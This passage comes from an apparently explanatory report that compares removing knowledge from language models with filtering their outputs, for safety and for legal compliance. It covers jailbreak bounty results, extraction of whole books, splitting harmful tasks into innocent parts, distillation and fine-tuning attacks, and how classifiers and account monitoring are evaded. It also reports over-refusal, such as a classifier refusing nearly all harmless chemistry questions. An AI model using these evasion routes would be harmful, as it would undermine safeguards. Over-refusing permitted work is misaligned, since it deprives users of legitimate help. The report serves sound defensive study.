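Shah and colleagues would accept less than removal. They argue that making a capability harder to restore would reduce risk, "particularly for closed models kept behind an API". This is probably because someone using a model through an API can only prompt it, while someone with open weights can undo a shallow change with a short training run. A method that fails for an open model may therefore still be useful for a closed one, which is compatible with the narrow version's claim that removal matters most for open models.

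This is a good reason to change a closed model's weights, but it doesn't show that the knowledge must be removed. Shah and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether any unlearning method truly removes knowledge, and they recommend such methods because they suppress it. Suppression adds a safeguard that still works if a filter fails. They also warn that full removal has so far been technically hard to achieve, and that it may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical.

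They discuss gradient routing, a technique in which the developer directs what the model learns from harmful documents into one part of the network during training, then deletes that part. If the developer mislabels a few harmful documents as harmless, the model may still store what it learns from them in the part to be deleted. In simple tests with some wrong labels, gradient routing worked better than filtering the data, but it might still significantly reduce the model's general abilities.

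Anthropic has tried more than one approach with its closed models. In a statement quoted by the news site ITPro, the company said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Claude Opus 4.7's cybersecurity abilities during training. It also added safeguards that block risky requests. It left the knowledge in two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Opus 4.8. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers get Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. If Anthropic had removed the knowledge from the shared model, it would have needed a separate model for this group.

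### Capability control in three layers

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) take a more demanding position in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*. They define alignment as making a model follow human intentions and values. What counts as aligned depends on context, because an answer that is fine in a classroom may be dangerous elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control instead sets hard limits that apply in every context. For example, a model under such a limit would never give detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, regardless of who asked or why.

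Siddiqui and colleagues divide the possible controls into three layers.

| Layer | What the developer can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Filter the training data, select it carefully or generate it artificially | The developer has to find nearly all the material that teaches the unwanted ability |
| Learning | Train the model to refuse, apply unlearning, or train it against simulated attacks | Further training can reverse the effect |
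| System | Use system prompts, filters, monitoring of the model's reasoning and limits on its access to tools | Anyone who has the weights can bypass these controls |

Unlearning can often work with an incomplete set of examples if they are representative of the unwanted ability. System controls can sometimes offer a guarantee that training can't. If every document a model reads carries a reliable security label, the developer can forbid the model to operate a bank account after an untrusted document has influenced its output. But reliable labels are hard to get, and tracing a document's influence can take more computation than producing the answer.

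They want developers to combine all three layers because each can fail. They think controlling the training data is the most robust defence for open models, and they prefer system controls for a model that might combine harmless facts into something harmful. These recommendations clearly support the narrow version of the view. They support the broad version less, because they include removal for closed models only as one defence among several, and the paper doesn't measure how much safety removal adds to good filters.

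They also suspect that capability control causes most of the performance loss that people usually blame on alignment. Their evidence is that models with safety training often refuse harmless requests. They think spreading the work across the layers would reduce this loss, but this remains a conjecture.

### Useful knowledge and unclear boundaries

One objection to removal is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected for anyone to take out the hazardous part without harming the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that imperfect removal is still worthwhile because it makes attacks harder, and most attackers have limited resources. That is a good answer to the claim that removal is futile, but it doesn't address the harm to useful knowledge.

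Limited evidence suggests that filtering does little harm to unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of these abilities, even though their stricter filter discarded 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a later stage. They caution that losing so much data might have effects that standard tests miss. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that filtering was also selective in models trained on protein data, although its effects didn't necessarily survive further training.

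When a developer removes knowledge from a model, unrelated abilities are easier to preserve than related ones. A vaccine researcher, for example, needs virology, and some of what they need may be material the developer wants to remove. Filtering whole documents makes the problem worse because, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, unwanted text often appears in otherwise harmless documents.

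O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use knowledge in a separate database that a model could consult only for trusted users. This could work behind an API, but the provider would have to decide whom to trust, which Roger thinks is often impossible. Trusted users might also get worse answers than they would from a model that had learned the subject. Human experts search for information in their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

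The developer also has to decide exactly what knowledge to remove. In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) ask whether a model that must forget how to make bombs should lose only the step-by-step instructions or much of the relevant chemistry too. Even a single fact can be hard to isolate. It's unclear whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

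When the aim is to delete particular training documents, a model retrained without them shows what the result should be. There is no such standard for "knowledge of bomb-making", so the developer has to make a policy decision. Yoon and colleagues would not call this unlearning. They also agree that if the only aim is to control a model's outputs, it's often enough for the model not to answer.

O'Brien and colleagues avoided deciding where the boundary lies by using WMDP's existing biology questions as their target. Cybersecurity may be harder, because finding a weakness to repair takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. Casper and colleagues consider whether filtering can limit such closely connected abilities an open question.

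Filters need boundaries too, but a developer can change a filter after a complaint or use different filters for different customers. Removal sets the same boundary for everyone who uses the model. This inflexibility matters little for a private phone number, since hardly any other knowledge depends on it, and perhaps little for detailed weapon instructions. It is a serious objection to removing a whole subject such as virology from a model that doctors and scientists use.

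### Deciding before the danger is known

The most reliable way to keep knowledge out of a model is to filter the training data, but the developer then has to choose what to leave out before seeing what the model can do. Filtering takes little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% as much for it as for training. However, a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter didn't work, and then have to start again. Casper and colleagues cite one implementation that proved ineffective on gpt-oss. Trial runs with small models help, but Roger warns that they won't perfectly predict what a large one will learn.

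Distillation lets the developer decide what to remove after a model has been trained. The developer tests the model, suppresses any dangerous abilities that turn up, and trains a new model on the suppressed model's outputs. This takes far more computing power than ordinary unlearning, and it doesn't address dangers that the tests missed.

A company that keeps its model behind an API can wait even longer to remove knowledge. When it learns of a danger, it can add a filter that day or restore an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A developer that publishes the weights has to finish any removal before release, based only on the dangers testers have found by then.

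## The view that legal duty decides

When a developer has a legal duty, it may not matter who might extract knowledge from the model, although the cases for output control and for removal both depend on that. If the developer may not legally hold someone's phone number, even a perfect filter does not satisfy the law, because the number is still in the weights. The same filter may be enough if the law forbids only disclosing the number.

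### Holding, disclosing and training

*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the stricter reading of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Under this reading, language models count as personal data, so people sometimes have a right to have their information deleted from the model itself. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary published on a law firm's blog, supplies an argument for this reading, which is that a filter only stops the data from showing and so doesn't reduce the interference with a person's rights.

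The strict reading assumes that the model holds the data, and Bogen and colleagues say that how the right to erasure applies to models is still under debate. Someone has to test the model to find out whether it holds the data, because checking the training set isn't enough. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Models in the dark* that a model may fail to memorise a record it was trained on, and may produce facts that were never in its data.

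US copyright law is closer to a rule against disclosure. Copying a work to train a model may be fair use, according to Bogen and colleagues, but courts are less likely to excuse an output that closely resembles the original. A filter that blocks such outputs therefore addresses the more serious legal risk.

Sometimes the complaint is about the training itself, rather than what the model stores or discloses. Bogen and colleagues say that if a developer used someone's data without consent, suppressing outputs might not be a relevant remedy. Yoon and colleagues give an example that involves no private information. A developer trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions from another company's model. A filter can stop the new model from repeating those solutions, but even if nobody tries to get around the filter, the model will still be better at mathematics. If the developer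 has to undo the effect of the training, the model must lose any ability it would not have had without those solutions.

### Safety and compliance compared

Hazardous knowledge left in the weights does no harm if nobody can use it, unless, as Roger fears, the model itself might act on it. Removing knowledge to comply with the law differs from removing it for safety on this point and several others.

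| | Safety-driven removal | Compliance-driven removal |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Someone who wants the knowledge and will work to get it | Possibly nobody |
| Where the harm lies | In use | In storage, disclosure or training, depending on the law |
| Standard | Withstands the best attack that the adversary could make | Often reasonable effort |
| Leaks | One may be a disaster | One usually affects one person or work, so repeated leaks matter more |
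| Who must be convinced | The developer's safety staff and outside testers | The person who complained, a regulator or a court |
| Deadline | Before release, or before someone exploits the danger | Set by law |
| The same facts from other sources | Count | May not count if the developer used those sources lawfully |

Some laws are stricter than the right-hand column suggests. Bogen and colleagues note that the penalties for infringing US copyright include damages, destruction of the infringing material and criminal sanctions.

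A regulator also needs different evidence from a safety team. A safety team can measure how much training brings the knowledge back and judge whether that amount is enough. But *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) notes that under deletion laws, data is either deleted or not, while existing tests can give only a probability.

The test also has to fit the legal duty. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a meeting at which researchers advised data protection regulators. If the aim is to prevent word-for-word copying, testers should look for exact copies, not summaries. If the aim is privacy, they should look for the facts, however the model words them.

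Legal deadlines can rule out the most thorough methods. California gives a business 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, calls erasure one of the most frequently exercised rights under the GDPR. A developer can't retrain a large model for each request. Withholding hazardous biology, by contrast, is usually a single decision for each model, and the developer can plan the work before release.

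The last row of the table makes the biggest technical difference. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, define each task by the model that the developer should try to imitate. To delete particular records, the developer tries to match the usual standard,

A(D without F)

which is a model trained on all the data D except the forget set F. To delete a whole subject, the developer tries to match

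A(D without F\*)

where F\* contains every document in the training data that teaches the subject. The developer will rarely have found all of them, so F is only a sample of F\*, and the method has to generalise from it. Triantafillou and colleagues call the first task "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the second.

Suppose F is one article about a virus, and a hundred other articles in the training data contain the same facts. A model trained without F would still contain those facts, so deleting F's influence might require almost no change to the model. That would not help if the aim was to withhold the biology.

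A method or test that suits one task can therefore fail at the other. For example, a membership inference attack tests whether a particular text was in the training data. This is a sensible check after a deletion request, but a model could pass it for every document in F and still retain the biology knowledge from the rest of F\*. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite experiments with corrupted training data, in which methods designed for a complete forget set failed catastrophically when given only part of the corrupted data.

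A person's erasure request doesn't fit the first formula as neatly as this suggests. Yoon and colleagues say that a correctly unlearned model may still give an answer that also appears in data the developer is authorised to use. But someone who wants her phone number erased is unlikely to want the developer to delete one web page and keep another with the same number. If her right covers the number wherever it appears, F has to include every copy. Inferences complicate matters further because, according to Bogen and colleagues, California's regulators treat inferred facts as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile.

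### Keeping data in order to block it

A filter for one person's phone number has to hold the number or something derived from it, so a developer with a duty to hold no copy would be creating a second one. That copy may be easier to steal, because a blocklist puts the details that people most wanted to hide in one file, whereas nobody can simply look up a number in the weights. Bogen and colleagues mention an older case, in which Facebook asked people to upload intimate images of themselves to another of its tools so that it could recognise and remove copies shared without their consent.

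The developer could instead store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the phone number. This alone gives little protection because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers. A thief could compute the code for each one and look for matches, unless the computation also used a secret key.

A general rule against giving out private phone numbers doesn't require a list of them. The French data protection regulator, the CNIL, prefers such rules to blacklists, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. However, the system then has to classify numbers as private or not, and it will sometimes block a pharmacy's number or give out a private one.

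Removal has a similar problem, because the developer needs the number as a forget set while unlearning it and has to recognise it again when collecting data for the next model. Regulators seem willing to accept some retention for this purpose. In draft guidelines on gathering training data from the web, the EDPB (2026) suggests opt-out lists, on which people identify themselves so that developers can leave their data out. It would be odd to read a duty to delete as forbidding the record needed to keep the data out of later models. A duty to hold nothing is therefore probably rarer than the strict reading implies.

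Hazardous biology raises no such conflict, because a developer may generally keep virology papers to train a filter. It should guard any dangerous ones.

Some material is unlawful to possess at all, and sexual images of children are the clearest case. A developer can't keep copies to build a filter, and filtering the outputs doesn't excuse having the images in a training set. The developer may have to recognise such images from digital fingerprints supplied by a body that is allowed to hold them. Bogen and colleagues single out illegal content as an area where removal may be necessary, though not sufficient.

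### One model and two requests

Suppose a developer's model has memorised a woman's home address and the details of an illness from an old web forum, and she asks the developer to erase them. The developer also decides that the model should not help anyone make a virus more dangerous.

Behind a closed API, filters may be enough for the biology if they can withstand determined users. They may not be enough for the woman's request, even if no user ever extracts her data. If the duty covers storage, the developer has to change the model, though Graßhoff and colleagues point out that it only has to update its own service.

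With a fine-tuning API, the danger from the biology depends on what customers can train back into the model. For the woman, it also matters how many models now contain her data. Correcting the original model doesn't change the private versions customers have already derived from it. Graßhoff and colleagues call derived models that nobody can properly trace "models in the dark". The API provider hosts its customers' models, so it should at least be able to find them.

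The developer can let a trusted biologist use the full model inside the company. But trusting researchers isn't enough to meet the woman's erasure request, because a duty not to store her data would also cover their copies and archived checkpoints, unless the law allowed a reason for keeping them.

Somebody who steals the weights may be able to extract anything the developer hadn't already removed, whether the address or the biology. The developer can't erase anything from the thief's copy, so a regulator might ask whether it had guarded the weights properly and acted on the woman's request in time. Good answers could protect the developer from a penalty, but they would not make a thief with the biology any less dangerous.

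Open release reverses the comparison. The developer has to remove the biology before release, because one capable user may be enough to cause a disaster, but the legal duty may be modest if the woman's request arrives after release. Graßhoff and colleagues read the GDPR as requiring a developer that has published a model to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform others who hold the data. They think it is nearly impossible to reach everyone who has downloaded a popular model, and note that Meta's Llama models have had over a billion downloads.

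The developer of the open model may therefore have done everything the law requires while the woman's address remains on thousands of computers. The developer of the closed model could be in breach even if no one ever gets her address through the API.

### Outputs and reasonable effort

In practice, courts and regulators may demand much less than the strict reading implies. Bogen and colleagues suggest that authorities may expect a company to make its best efforts to remove the data and suppress related outputs, and may not seek massive fines if something similar still appears. The EU's highest court has already accepted that a search engine can hide results about a person without necessarily deleting the stored data. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk of disclosure against the cost of retraining.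 According to Gray and Smith, most developers already rely on filters.

Outputs may even determine whether the duty applies to the model. The CNIL exempts anonymous models, and it doesn't consider a model anonymous if someone can extract personal data from it. A developer might therefore argue that if nobody can extract the woman's address, the model doesn't hold it in the legal sense. The attacker's access would then matter after all, because whether someone can extract the address depends on what they can do to the model.

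Privacy World rejects the comparison between language models and search engines. When a search engine removes a result, the person who asked can check that it is gone, and the removal undoes the harm. A language model's developer can only filter the model's output. Privacy World also says that compliance is coming closer to "a defensible record of diligence" than to a demonstrable reduction in interference. It does not object to such a standard, but wants regulators to say openly that they are applying it. Under that standard, developers may be able to comply without removing anything from the model. Graßhoff and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that filters should be more than an emergency measure for cases where every other option would be disproportionate.

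Even a lenient standard requires more than controlling outputs. A developer may still have to delete the woman's data from its training sets, which is far easier than deleting it from the weights and helps to keep it out of the next model. What counts as reasonable effort can also change. For sensitive data such as health details, the EDPB draft calls for filters immediately and for developers to consider unlearning in the longer term. If reliable removal became easy, a developer that still relied on a filter would find it hard to claim it had done all it reasonably could.

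## Closed APIs and determined users

The original argument for controlling outputs assumed that users ask ordinary questions and don't adapt when the model refuses. Some people do adapt, and a few will keep trying for days. The best safeguards at closed APIs now make it slow and expensive for them to extract hazardous knowledge, but skilled testers still succeed. Filters also let through answers that are harmless on their own, as they should, and a determined user can learn a lot by combining them.

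### How a current safeguard stack works

Providers now combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes those used for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in 2026. They include refusal training, classifiers that check conversations as they happen, searches of past traffic, and action against people who misuse the model.

Anthropic's classifiers start from a "constitution", a written description of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company uses it to generate many artificial examples, then trains the classifiers on them. The 2025 system had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier read the answer as the model produced it and could stop it partway through. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can revise the constitution and retrain the classifiers without changing the model they protect.

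That design checked answers separately from questions, but some harmful answers look innocent without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced it with an "exchange classifier" that checks both together. This was more reliable but took 50% more compute to run, so they looked for a first check that used little compute and could pass suspicious exchanges to a better classifier.

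They settled on a linear probe, which uses the activations that the protected model computes anyway. If a is the list of activations at the latest token, the probe calculates

p = σ(w · a + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. The output p estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful. During training, the probe's score is an average over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't condemn a whole answer. The calculation costs almost nothing. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 operations per token, against some 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

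When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system calls the separate classifier and combines the two raw scores (the values before σ):

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

The combination catches more than either alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes. Only about 5.5% of real traffic reaches the second stage.

Other controls apply to accounts. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes training the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A provider can also ban such users. Access tiers loosen the controls for people the provider trusts. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reports that OpenAI has such a scheme, called Daybreak, for vetted cyberdefenders, and Anthropic's arrangement for Mythos 5 is similar.

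### What the testers achieved

Anthropic ran a bounty programme in which people tried to break successive versions of its classifiers with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most or all questions in an area. The test had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them and each of those answers was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

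| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real queries refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

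About 1,736 hours of attacks on the last system produced one success, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions, whereas four attacks on the first system did, after an average of 27 hours each. The refusal figures include justified refusals, so the rate of false refusals is lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a refusal rate of 0.38% and 23% extra computation for the system Anthropic described in 2025.

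The cost certainly improved, but the improvement in security is harder to judge because the counts are so small. If the last system were exactly as vulnerable as the one before it, testers making 198,000 attempts would still find at most one vulnerability about half the time. The third system was also weaker than it appears from its row, because experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. And an attack that gets a full answer to only one question isn't a high-risk vulnerability by this definition, although some attackers may want only one answer.

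The grading may err in the other direction. A language model checks each answer against a list of expected technical details. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tried a similar grading method on chemical procedures and found that it detected only 10.5% of the mistakes they had planted. Some of the successes in the table may have been recipes that don't work. Jailbreaks also tend to make a model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science exam fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

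A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all of a model's users, most of whom presumably never ask about chemistry, so chemists may see far more refusals. A demonstration version of Anthropic's first classifiers refused 99.92% of the harmless questions that Kaunismaa and colleagues asked about making organic compounds. It also refused to name the easiest and safest chemical to make. The newer system is probably much better, but its probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

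OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the model is also better at avoiding unnecessary refusals. Refusing 91.5% would not be enough alone against a persistent user, because about one request in twelve still gets through, leaving the classifiers and account checks to deal with it.

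The UK government's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the effort required varied widely. For biological misuse, one leading model took an expert 40 times as long to break as another model released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, describes the increase as from ten minutes to seven hours. It also reports that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies credits the gains to engineering work, because more capable models were hardly any harder to break. If he is right, a developer gets protection only for the subjects it chooses to do that work on.

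In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Six hours, or even thirty, is not long for someone planning a serious attack. But these testers are unusually skilled, and they presumably didn't have to worry about losing their accounts. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts to find one vulnerability. A customer who sent even a few hundred prompts about nerve agents would risk a ban, and the provider could use those prompts to fix the weakness. If the provider monitors accounts well, the published times probably understate how hard a real attack would be, but they aren't evidence that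 the model is unable to help.

Removal would support that claim, at least for knowledge the user can't supply and the model can't work out from what remains. This would be removal's clearest advantage at a closed API.

### Whole books from commercial models

Several commercial models have reproduced long passages of copyrighted text, and in one case nearly a whole novel, despite their filters. Copyrighted text should be easier to suppress than weapons knowledge, because the developer knows the exact words the model must not output and a filter could compare the output with them. Shankar and colleagues therefore rated behavioural suppression as sufficient for copyrighted text.

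Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models in August and September 2025. They worked through ordinary APIs and saw only text, without token probabilities. They tried 13 books, 11 of them in copyright in the United States. To measure how much of a book they had extracted, they calculated

recall = m / |B|

where |B| is the number of words in the book and m is the number that the model reproduced in the right order, within nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Shorter matches counted for nothing, because they might be coincidence, so the measure tends to underestimate the copying. The results for the first Harry Potter book were as follows.

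| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage, in words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues had to jailbreak Claude and GPT-4.1 first, but not Gemini or Grok. They chose different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by risk.

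They also extracted at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude. The last two are out of copyright. Most of their other attempts yielded 10% of a book or less, though even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that they got from Grok came to about 3,700 words. As a check, they tried a novel published after the developers had finished collecting training data, and could not get any of the models to continue even its opening.

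GPT-4.1's figure is low because suppression worked: the model refused to continue after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a refusal doesn't show that the rest of the book is missing from the weights.

The researchers informed the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Their procedure still worked on some of the systems by then, though Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat app. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested and may have better filters.

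These results are consistent with suppression being sufficient for copyrighted text, since a stricter filter could have caught passages thousands of words long. But they show that having filters isn't evidence that the filters work. Removal would prevent this kind of extraction even by users who get past the filters. But as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the developer would have to find more than the exact copies, since people have quoted Harry Potter all over the web.

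### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

In January 2025 a man detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel, killing one person and injuring seven. He had used ChatGPT, but *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) points out that he asked it, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, not how to build a bomb. A filter that blocked questions like that would make the model much less useful to everyone else.

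Brown and colleagues studied a deliberate version of this problem. They assume that an attacker has a strong closed model, which refuses harmful requests, and a weak open one, which doesn't refuse but lacks the necessary knowledge. The attacker uses the weak model to divide a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, gets answers from the strong model, and has the weak model put them together. The strong model's contribution is

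Δ = r(attack) − r(weak)

where r(attack) is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with both models and r(weak) is the share that the weak model completes alone. A benchmark can detect this contribution only if its tasks are too hard for the weak model. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 in biology, plus some in cybersecurity. They wanted questions that the weak models usually got wrong, that well-guarded models refused, and that strong models could answer when they didn't refuse.

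The table gives the percentage of the biology questions that each strong model helped to answer correctly.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best ordinary jailbreak | Task split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

Splitting the task made the largest difference with GPT-5, which was the best at refusing direct requests and resisting jailbreaks. With Gemini, which answered most of the questions anyway, an ordinary jailbreak worked better than splitting the task. Better refusals may therefore move determined users to a method that refusals don't address.

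The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% exaggerates what GPT-5 contributed. The questions were multiple-choice and refusals counted as wrong, so guessing would have scored much higher than 1.3%. The weak model alone did about as well as guessing, so it is the fairer comparison. Brown and colleagues also treated the answer that several strong models agreed on as correct. And choosing the right option in a biology quiz is much easier than making a pathogen.

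Their detection results, measured by AUC, depend less on these choices. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A widely available safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

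A provider can do better by looking at all of a user's prompts. Brown and colleagues kept each user's most suspicious prompts and had a classifier judge them together. With the larger Llama 3 70B as the classifier, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers who anticipated the defence could still make it produce many more false alarms. OpenAI mentions a similar aim for Astra, whose safeguards take more account of context from other conversations.

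This defence depends on knowing which prompts come from the same person. Roger doubted that companies can know much about who is behind an account. An attacker with several accounts can spread the questions among them, and may also use more than one provider, so that no single provider sees the whole task.

Removing knowledge would help only where one of the parts requires it. If the developer has removed the strong model's knowledge of how to make a virus more transmissible, the model can't supply that step, however innocently the user asks. But GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the parts because they looked like ordinary biology, and much of that belongs to Roger's category of permitted knowledge put to a forbidden use. Monitoring users burdens honest ones less than removing such knowledge would, but it offers weaker protection against attackers who can hide their identity.

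### Answers that train another model

A user can also distil a closed model by training another model on its answers, which copies abilities without anyone stealing the weights. The user can then run the second model without the provider's filters or monitoring.

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested whether this works with harmless answers. They took open models that no longer refused anything and trained them on a closed model's answers about ordinary chemistry, after excluding chemicals that might be useful for weapons. They then measured how well the open models handled eight tasks related to chemical weapons. If W is the open model's score before this training, F its score afterwards and S the score of the closed model without safeguards, the share of the gap that the training closed is

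(F − W) / (S − W)

If the open model scored 2 before training and 3 after, and the closed model scored 4, the training would have closed half the gap.

When trained on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B closed 38.8% of the gap and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B closed 24.7%. Training on chemistry textbooks did little, and sometimes made the models worse. When Kaunismaa and colleagues used answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, Llama 3.3 70B closed 71.1% of the gap, which was still measured to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than to Opus. This suggests that an open model can become more dangerous after its release because a better closed model has appeared, even if its developer changes nothing.

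These figures are rough because they come from eight tasks and another language model graded the answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues designed a better grading method than the list of technical details. It agreed with human experts 88% of the time on which of two answers was better, but it missed about half of the planted mistakes.

Anthropic's classifiers offered essentially no protection. The demonstration system refused nearly all the direct questions about organic chemistry, but it allowed enough related answers for Llama to close 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% using answers from a similar Claude model without the classifiers. In a separate comparison, answers on openly harmful subjects closed 50.9% of the gap and answers on harmless ones closed 33.7%. A provider that successfully blocks harmful answers therefore reduces what the second model learns, but can't reduce it to zero without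 also blocking everyday chemistry.

Removing weapons knowledge from the closed model would not solve this problem either, since the open model's training material contained none. The open model gained skill in chemistry instead. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that answers on more distant subjects helped much less, which they find somewhat reassuring because a developer might need to remove only a limited range of harmless abilities. But that range would include work that many chemists do. They also suggest vetting customers before giving them access to advanced science, though they admit this wouldn't be perfect.

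Suppression can protect an isolated fact from distillation in a way that it can't protect a general skill. If a filter blocks a private phone number every time, the number never appears in the answers, so another model can't learn it by training on them.

Companies also distil closed models for commercial reasons, on a far larger scale. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They say Moonshot, for example, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

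The companies mostly wanted abilities such as reasoning, programming and customer service, which American developers sell to any paying customer. Neither removing knowledge from the weights nor filtering dangerous subjects could withhold these abilities without ruining the product. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the companies reached the models through cloud providers, resellers and a gray market of intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. This is a problem for account monitoring in general, because someone splitting up a harmful task could use the same intermediaries.

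The advisory dates DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models involved, and those weren't released until August and September 2025. The general accusation has more support. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation earlier in the year. China's embassy rejected a similar White House claim in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

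Knowledge that a closed API withholds may soon become available elsewhere. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Distillation may be part of the reason, but the comparison doesn't show how much it contributed.

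The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could make the stolen ones less useful without alerting the distillers. It could also harm honest customers whom the provider wrongly suspects, because they may rely on a subtly worse answer, whereas after a refusal they would know to look elsewhere.

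## Fine-tuning APIs

The provider of a fine-tuning API keeps its filters, but a customer's examples can undo refusal training almost as easily as they could in an open model. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten apparently harmless examples led a model to comply with 80.8% of harmful requests. A developer should therefore assume that customers can reach any knowledge that only refusal training protects. Customers can also train the model to write in a form that the filters don't recognise.

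The customer supplies the examples and often chooses some training settings, such as the number of passes through the data. The provider decides which settings to offer. It can also refuse the job after screening the data, mix examples of good behaviour into the customer's data, test the tuned model before switching it on, filter its traffic and delete it. The cipher paper assumes that an attacker can set even the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, but still treats a fine-tuning API as a narrower target than open weights.

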